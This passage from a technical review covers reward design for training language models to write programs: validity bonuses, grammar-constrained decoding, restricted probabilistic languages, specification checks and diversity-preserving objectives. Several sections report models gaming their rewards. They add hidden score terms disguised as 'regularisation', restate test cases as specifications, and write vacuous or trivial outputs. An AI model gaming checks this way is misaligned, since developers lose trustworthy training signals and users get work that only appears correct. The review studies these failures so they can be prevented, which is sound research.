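A developer could also lower the validity bonus during training, for example from 0.2 at the start to 0 by the halfway point. The bonus would help while correct programs are rare and disappear before it could compete with the reward for correctness. The experiments in *AUXSPEC*, *GDPO* and *COBALT* kept their reward values fixed throughout each run, so they do not test this. In a controlled test, a developer would train the same model separately with no bonus, a fixed bonus and a fading bonus, using several seeds for each.

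Under GRPO, the size of the validity bonus has no effect in groups without a correct program. Gradually reducing the bonus would therefore leave its influence in those groups unchanged until the bonus reached zero, when the influence would disappear at once. The influence would decline gradually only under a method such as RLOO, or one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

It is also hard to choose when to end the bonus. If it ends too early, the model still writes too few valid programs to find a correct one. If it ends too late, the model may have settled on empty programs, as FormaRL's compile-only model did, and the remaining reward has nothing to reinforce. The right time differs between problems. A small fixed credit avoids this difficulty because its effect reverses separately on each problem as the model begins to solve it. In Wang and colleagues' 27B run, the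 average advantage of slow programs went from +0.10 in the first 40 steps to −0.17 in the last 48, although the reward never changed.

### Making invalid programs impossible

Validity needs no reward if the model can't write an invalid program. Before the model picks each token, grammar-constrained generation gives zero probability to any token that can't lead to a program the grammar allows, then rescales the other probabilities. After `print(44 + 19`, for example, the model could add an operator or a closing bracket, but it couldn't end the program.

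*Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel et al., 2018) combined this kind of constraint with a reward for correct programs in Karel, a small teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Developers now apply the same kind of constraint to large language models, often to guarantee that an output is well-formed JSON, a common data format.

With such a constraint, every program in a group parses, so a reward for parsing would give no program an advantage. The constraint also removes the incentive to write trivial programs, because their advantage in the break-even formula comes entirely from serious attempts that turn out invalid.

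Countdown's language is simple enough that the grammar could allow only expressions that use each given number exactly once. With three numbers, there are 6 orders, 16 choices of two operators and 2 ways to place the brackets, which makes 192 expressions. At least 12 of them add 44, 19 and 35 to reach 98, so choosing an expression at random would solve that puzzle about 6% of the time. The grammar constraint would guarantee everything that earned the first 0.50 of the five-part reward, so the whole reward could go to reaching the target.

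In a general programming language, a grammar can't guarantee that a program will run. It accepts `print(44 + 19 + x)` even if `x` has no value. A stricter constraint could track which variables exist, but no constraint can rule out every crash or endless loop without also ruling out some good programs. Constraining the whole output would also prevent the model from reasoning in ordinary language first, which may have reduced the Countdown students' coverage. Developers can avoid this by applying the grammar only to the program.

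Masking tokens also distorts the model's choices. Suppose a model begins a program in style A with probability 0.6 and in style B with probability 0.4. It then completes 10% of the A programs and 90% of the B programs validly. Among the valid programs that it would write without a constraint, the share in style A is

0.6 × 0.1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14%

With masking, the model still samples style A 60% of the time, because style A has a valid completion. The mask then forces the model into completions to which it assigned low probability, and these may be valid but poor.

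The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish validly without the constraint. In the example, this restores the 14%. That chance is hard to estimate. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024) estimates it from earlier samples and refines the estimates as more are drawn. Generating programs without the constraint and discarding the invalid ones is simpler and also gives the right proportions, but here it would take an average of 2.4 attempts per valid program, and far more for a model that rarely writes valid code.

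### Making the language itself safer

A constraint can exclude more than broken syntax. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) studied programs that describe how data might have arisen. The reward for such a program is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed data, so a better explanation should score higher. But ordinary probabilistic languages let a program add any number to its own score.

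Three coin flips have eight possible results. A program that models a fair coin gives each a probability of 1/8, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the program also adds log 16 to its score, it reports 2 for each result and a total of 16. Its score is much higher, but its predictions are no better. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking, which they define as occurring whenever a program's reported probabilities for all possible data do not add up to 1.

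The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO to write programs for this kind of data. Both training runs produced hacked programs by step 5. An honest program can't score above 0 here, because no probability exceeds 1, yet some programs reached the researchers' cap of 20. In some, the added term had an innocent name such as "regularisation". The hacked programs were valid, so a check that the code ran would not have caught them. They remained rare in these short runs of under 30 steps. Only 64 of 17,522 valid programs scored above 0 in one run, and 42 of 17,042 in the other.

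The remedy is a restricted language with three conditions:

- The program must use each data point exactly once, by comparing it with a probability distribution. After that, it can reuse the value freely.
- The program can't add arbitrary terms to its score.
- The program can't add two distributions together in a way that makes their total probability exceed 1.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that no program in this language can hack the likelihood. Each data point contributes one factor, each factor comes from a proper distribution, and nothing else can change the score, so the likelihood's total over all possible data must be 1. They also show that a program's expected score equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the data's true distribution and the program's, so raising the expected score means fitting the data better. Restricting the language therefore closes the gap between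 proxy and goal, and the reward doesn't have to correct for it.

The restrictions make some useful programs illegal. Karwowski and colleagues built a checker for Stan, a widely used statistical language, and examined 1,163 existing Stan models. About 62% complied with the restrictions, either as written or after minor changes. They estimate that two additions would raise the share to 79.5%. Their checker for another language, PyMC, rejected all 20 hacked programs in a test set and accepted the only honest one. One honest program is too few to show how often the checker would reject good work.

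This approach works because honest probabilistic programs share a property that a checker can enforce for any data. Ordinary programs have no equivalent property. `print(28)` is correct for one task and wrong for another, so no restriction on the language can separate correct programs from incorrect ones unless it takes the task into account.

### Rewarding a better check of meaning

When neither the validity reward nor the language can enforce the intended meaning, the developer has to check it more closely. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Dafny. Its models received a working program without its specification and had to write one. Verification can't catch a weak specification, as Tan's packing task showed. For example, the clause `ensures true` passes for every program.

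To measure how much a specification says, Huang and colleagues built tests from wrong outputs. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them to give the real outputs, and the language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. A good specification should reject these. For a program that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty, the tests might be:

| Input | Real output | Wrong output |
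|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 |

If a specification covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, it rejects just the 3. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects the 14 and the 100 too.

The reward gives 0.05 if the output contains a Dafny program, another 0.15 if the program compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. It adds up to 0.50 more in proportion to the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Both specifications above verify, but the weaker one scores 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875.

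On these stages alone, the vacuous specification `ensures true` would still earn 0.50, half of the reward, while a serious specification that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward to vacuous specifications, or to outputs that change the program or assume what they should prove. This is the break-even problem again, and they address it by eliminating the reward for the trivial option instead of adjusting it.

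They tested the parts of the reward by training a 1.5B model without some of them. On longer programs not seen in training, specifications from the model trained with the full reward rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs on a single attempt, compared with 17.8% before reinforcement learning and 19.1% when the reward left out the tests of wrong outputs. Rewarding verification alone thus improved the specifications slightly, probably because the rule against vacuous ones still applied, but they did not test that rule separately.

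Dropping the verification stage had the opposite effect. The specifications rejected 29.4% of wrong outputs, but they verified less often than before training. A specification that no output can satisfy rejects every output, right or wrong. As in FormaRL, the validity check and the meaning check each prevent an exploit that the other allows.

In this setting, better specifications also made more programs pass verification, the easily checked property. For the 7B model, the share that verified on a single attempt rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%. Dafny checks each part of a program using only the specifications of the other parts it calls, so a vague specification in one place can make a proof fail elsewhere.

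Wang and colleagues tested more directly what a check of meaning contributes by retraining their 9B model without the language-model judges, so that any specification that passed its tests earned full reward. Success on held-out problems rose to 35.8% over the first 100 steps, then fell to 20.0% by step 150, while the training reward accepted 84.7% of specifications. The model had learned to restate the given test cases as the specification. The share of specifications that restated an answer, either in this way or as an algorithm, rose from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. The reward required specifications to pass tests as well as be valid, but this proxy still displaced the goal once the model had learned an easy way to satisfy it.

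These checks take work to build and run. Huang and colleagues spent about $250 constructing 58,256 tests, but scoring the outputs took nearly half of the training time. They could test only executable specifications, which excluded 17% of the otherwise suitable training programs. Tan's filter for Dafny tasks addresses the same problem by removing tasks whose specifications are too weak to be worth satisfying.

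A more basic limit is that Huang and colleagues compare each specification with the existing program. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes it perfectly includes the bug. Wang and colleagues start from the written problem instead, which is closer to what the user wanted, but they rely on language-model judges to read it. Two of them reviewed 100 specifications that had passed every check and confirmed 90.

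## Which training objectives keep a variety of correct answers?

The Countdown students recommend pairing a reward for validity with a training objective that preserves diversity. Researchers have tested several such objectives, mostly on mathematics and formal proofs. These objectives differ mainly in whether they preserve diversity among all of a model's outputs or only among the correct ones.

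### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties act on every output, correct or not. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible output the same probability.

With a binary reward and an entropy coefficient of τ, the best possible policy gives each wrong output e^(−1/τ) times the probability of each correct one. If 3 of 20 possible outputs are correct, the 17 wrong ones together get about 9% of the probability at τ = 0.25 and less than 0.1% at τ = 0.1. But a language model can write vastly more wrong programs than correct ones, so their tiny probabilities can add up.

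By the formula above, an entropy bonus always leaves some probability on wrong outputs, although Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state a theorem that a small enough coefficient leaves none. In their own simulation with 20 outputs, the wrong ones took a growing share as the coefficient rose. They also describe a problem specific to GRPO, which is that when every answer in a group is correct, only the entropy bonus is left in the update. The bonus then makes wrong answers more likely on a problem the model can already solve. They tried four coefficients on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and average pass@64 on mathematics ranged from 80.3% to 82.0%, compared with 81.9% without the bonus.

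A strong KL penalty can prevent a loss of coverage but does little to increase it. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write Lean proofs. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.02 to 0.1 stopped the success rate over many attempts from falling, but left it close to the starting model's. The penalty pulls every output back towards its starting probability, including the rare correct proofs that training would need to make more common. The KL penalty that failed to protect coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiments was a hundred times weaker.

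### Rewarding a group for one success

A pass@k objective gives credit to a set of k answers if at least one is correct. A problem that the model solves with probability p therefore contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k, as it does to the pass@k score. Ordinary training raises the average of p, so a small increase in p counts equally on every problem. Differentiating the contribution with respect to p gives the value of the same increase under the new objective, which is the factor that Bayesian Boundary Gating also uses:

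weight = k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 16, a problem the model solves 5% of the time has a weight of 16 × 0.95^15, or about 7.4. A problem it solves 80% of the time has a weight of 16 × 0.2^15, or about 0.0000000005. The weight equals 1 at a success rate of about 17%, so problems with a higher success rate count for less than in ordinary training.

Updates tend to change probabilities in proportion to their current size, so He and colleagues consider what happens when p rises by a fixed percentage. The gain in pass@k is then proportional to kp(1 − p)^(k − 1), which is largest at p = 1/k. For 16 attempts, the gain is largest on problems that the model solves in about 6% of attempts.

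The training program doesn't know p and has to work from a group of rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, consider every possible set of k rollouts from a group of n. In the version they use for their main experiments, with a binary reward, a correct answer earns credit only for the sets in which it is the sole success. If c rollouts are correct, the credit for each is

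C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

and wrong answers earn 0. The method in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also scores sets of answers, but divides by the standard deviation of their scores. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the exact formulas. The table applies both methods to groups of 16 with k = 8 and lists the advantage of each correct answer.

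| Correct answers in the group | GRPO | Sole-success credit | Pass@k with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts still learns from it under GRPO but not under either pass@k method, so the pass@k methods leave more of the update for harder problems. Under any of these methods, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with no correct answer.

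Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with ordinary rewards and with k = 8, using three seeds for each. For programming, they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. They also used the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where the model must infer a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. The figures are percentages.

| Model and task | pass@1, ordinary | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, ordinary | pass@16, k = 8 |
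|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In programming and mathematics, the models lost 2 to 4 points on a single attempt and gained 5 to 11 over sixteen attempts. The gains are several times the standard errors, which are below 1 point, but some smaller differences must be noise. For example, with ordinary training on programming, Llama's second attempt added 0.07 points and its next two added 1.77, although each attempt should add less than the one before.

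The ARC-AGI-1 results matter most for validity rewards, because correct answers were rare there and ordinary training stalled. The pass@k objective allowed learning to continue and also raised single-attempt accuracy, which Walder and Karkhanis attribute to better exploration.

They also trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The resulting model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and did better on pass@k at every larger k. Later work has focused on making the updates less noisy. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), for instance, proposes an estimator whose advantages average to zero.

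### Spreading probability over the correct answers

Training on one problem can make a model less likely to try an approach that another problem needs, so some methods protect rare correct answers directly.

He and colleagues found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs in a group. They therefore ranked the G rollouts in each group from most to least likely and paid correct ones

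1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

The most likely rollout earns about 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely earns 1. Wrong proofs earn 0 whatever their rank.

During a single pass through the training set, the starting model solved 7,707 of 9,600 theorems within 32 attempts each, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the new reward and a stronger KL penalty solved 8,023. Taking two optimisation steps on each batch, without the new reward, solved 8,008. GRPO limits how far one batch can raise an answer's probability, so once the common proofs reach the limit, further steps act mainly on the rare ones. Combining both changes solved 8,065.

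On 200 held-out theorems, the new reward substantially raised the success rate when the model had many attempts and slightly lowered it when the model had one or two. He and colleagues then trained on a larger set with both changes. Pass@32 rose from 78.3% to 84.3% and pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's existing version of the model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 84.8% and 87.5%. The new model's 1.3-point advantage at 128 attempts is barely larger than the noise.

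Lochab and colleagues aim for equal probability on every correct answer. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps GRPO's total advantage for the correct rollouts but divides it unevenly. If n rollouts are correct, each receives the share

(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over the correct rollouts)

Here q is the rollout's probability relative to the other correct rollouts, and τ sets how strongly the method favours rare answers. With τ = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, three correct rollouts with relative probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 receive 28%, 33% and 39% of the total, whereas GRPO would give each a third.

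The table shows average pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | GRPO | Entropy bonus | Pass@k objective | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8, 74.8 | 41.6, 75.0 | 35.1, 77.9 | 39.7, 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4, 79.7 | 48.0, 81.7 | 42.7, 79.9 | 47.6, 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1, 68.4 | 31.4, 69.0 | 28.8, 71.1 | 33.9, 73.2 |

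UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models and lost at most 2 points of pass@1 against GRPO, while the pass@k objective lost 5 to 7. UCPO's gain in pass@64 is less certain than it looks from the averages, because two of the five sets contain only 30 problems each. On the smallest model, three more solved problems from those sets account for more than half of the gain. Adding entropy to the advantages instead of the overall objective came within a point of UCPO's pass@64 on both 7B models.

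Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train the model towards the filtered model that Dymetman, one of their co-authors, also analyses: the starting model with its wrong outputs removed. Common correct answers therefore stay more common than rare ones. Before clipping, their reward for an answer is

(target probability ÷ current probability)^(1 − α) − 1

A wrong answer has a target probability of 0 and always receives a reward of −1. Suppose a correct answer should have a probability of 0.2 but currently has 0.05. With α = 0.25, its reward is 1.83. If its current probability is 0.8, its reward is −0.65 and it usually becomes less likely, although it is correct. With α = 0.999, the reward is almost exactly 0 in both cases, so the method treats all correct answers alike, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The developer can choose between accuracy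 and coverage by changing α.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on 200 Lean theorems with the same starting model as He and colleagues. The starting model overtook the model trained with standard GRPO at about 16 attempts per theorem. With α = 0.25, the trained model beat the starting model at every number of attempts and had the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested. He and colleagues' reward gave higher single-attempt success, but α = 0.25 was ahead from four attempts on. After training, only three theorems that the starting model could solve went unsolved in 256 attempts. With α near 1, single-attempt success matched that of standard reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from one task and one model, and the method is unstable at low α unless the developer caps the reward.

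### Two student experiments

Yang and Hansen tested a simpler reward for variety on Countdown. Each correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of λ, divided by the number of rollouts in the group that used the same expression. Trivial rearrangements counted as the same expression. The table shows results for 50 problems with 16 samples each.

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 | Distinct correct expressions per problem |
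|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.550 | 0.720 | 1.54 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.780 | 1.98 |
| λ = 1 | 0.328 | 0.680 | 1.76 |

The moderate bonus raised coverage and variety but lowered single-attempt success by 8 points. Doubling it made both success rates lower than with no bonus. This may be partly because the bonus can penalise correct answers. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and seven share an expression, then with λ = 0.5 those seven each receive a reward of 1.07 and the other receives 1.5, which gives the seven a negative advantage.

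Pass@16 improved by only three problems, about one standard error, and each setting had only one training run. A model that Yang and Hansen had trained on preferences between pairs of answers reached a pass@16 of 0.800 without the bonus, although its pass@1 was only 0.270.

Another student in the course trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to construct graphs (points joined by edges) that meet conditions such as containing no triangle. GRPO with a binary reward cut pass@16 on hard held-out problems from 0.750 to 0.500. The student then added a bonus for graphs whose edges differed from those of others in the group. On the 15 hard problems used in training, pass@16 was 0.667 with the binary reward alone and 0.933 with the bonus.

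On the held-out problems, the bonus recovered almost none of the loss. Four runs with the bonus averaged 0.531 and ranged from 0.375 to 0.625. There were only eight held-out problems, so the original loss was two problems and the average recovery was a quarter of a problem. The bonus may have worked on the training problems because the model had learned to vary its answers to those particular problems.

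### What variety costs

Several of these methods lowered single-attempt accuracy. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives a reason, using problems that a model can't tell apart. Suppose the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. The table shows three ways to choose between the answers.

| Probability of answering A | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99999 |

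Always answering A gives the best pass@1 but never solves the other problems. Matching the true proportions lowers pass@1 by 12 points but solves nearly every problem within sixteen attempts. The policy in the last row is the best for pass@16 alone, but only by a tiny margin, and its pass@1 is another 7 points lower because it ignores that A is more common.

*Beyond Sharpening* therefore proposes an objective based on strictly proper scoring rules, which give the highest expected score only when the model's probabilities match the true proportions. When the user needs one answer, a model with matching probabilities can still reach 70% by sampling many times and choosing the most common result.

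Some methods have raised accuracy and coverage together. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks. GRPO raised pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%, while the paper's new method raised them to 46.6% and 73.9%. These figures come from one seed. They also stop at 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues often saw coverage fall only with more attempts than that.

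Variety can also be superficial. Yang and Hansen's check counted 98 − (45 − 20) and (98 + 20) − 45 as different, although they are the same calculation in another order. UCPO and the reward used by He and colleagues both favour improbable text, and a correct answer can be improbable just because it is long or oddly worded. Lochab and colleagues did find more variety in the equations themselves after UCPO, where an average of 21.5% of the expressions in a correct solution were unique to that solution, compared with 18.2% after GRPO and 15.4% with the entropy bonus.

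None of these methods helps if the checker accepts wrong answers. A method that spreads probability over accepted answers will spread it over the wrong ones too. A pass@k objective gives a passing answer the most credit when no other answer passes, even if that answer is a cheat like the fake kernels described earlier. If the checker tests only validity, training could produce a wide variety of valid programs that all fail the task.

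### When coverage is worth the cost

Coverage is valuable when a system can make several attempts and reliably recognise a correct one. Lean proofs suit this well because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. In Walder and Karkhanis's programming experiments, the models trained for k = 8 were already ahead with two attempts, by 44.4% to 42.0% for Gemma and 68.4% to 67.5% for Llama.

Unit tests are less reliable. If a system returns the first program that passes, the chance that it is correct is

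p/(p + f)

where f is the chance that an attempt is wrong but still passes. With f = 0.01, this is 98% on a problem the model solves 60% of the time, but only 67% on one it solves 2% of the time. Further attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't improve this ratio. The problems where extra coverage adds most are therefore also the ones where a faulty checker does the most damage.

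Pass@1 is the better goal if the user will see one answer and nothing can check it. Coverage can still matter during training, because a model that keeps finding rare solutions has more to learn from. Training can therefore start with a larger k and switch to k = 1 later.

### Adding credit for validity

No published experiment appears to combine one of these objectives with a separate reward for programs that merely parse or run. Walder and Karkhanis came close in their programming experiments, which rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed and optimized the best reward among k programs. But a program that ran and failed every test earned nothing.

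The graph project partly rewarded validity, because its pseudocode gives the diversity bonus to any well-formed graph that differs from other well-formed graphs, even if it breaks the conditions. The student reported that with the largest bonus, the model drifted towards graphs that were varied but wrong. No run rewarded validity without variety, so the project can't separate their effects.

The break-even analysis suggests that a pass@k objective could make validity credit much safer. Suppose a valid but wrong program earns b, a correct one earns 1, and the objective is the best reward among k programs. As before, serious attempts are valid with probability v and correct with probability ρ. A set of k trivial programs earns b. A set of serious attempts earns less than that only if all k are invalid, and earns more if any is correct. Trivial programs therefore pay more only when

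1 − (1 − ρ)^k < (1 − v)^k × b/(1 − b)

With k = 1, this is the earlier break-even formula. If b is 0.2 and half of serious attempts are valid, the break-even accuracy is 12.5% for k = 1, 3.2% for k = 2, 0.4% for k = 4 and about 0.01% for k = 8.

The credit for validity would also fade without a schedule. If 12 programs in a group of 16 are valid and none is correct, any set of eight contains at least four valid programs. Under Walder and Karkhanis's method, no single program then improves the best reward in its set, so validity earns no advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation would weaken this protection when valid programs are rarer, because it would again cancel out the size of the credit in groups without a correct program.

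UCPO and the reward from He and colleagues would not have this effect. They change only how credit is divided among correct answers, so in a group with no correct answer, the validity bonus would act exactly as it does under GRPO.

Testing the students' recommendation would require running the ordinary and pass@k objectives, each with and without validity credit, all with the same prompt. The pass@k objective would probably raise coverage with or without the credit. It would protect against displacement only if it also reduced the gap in correctness between runs with the credit and runs without it.
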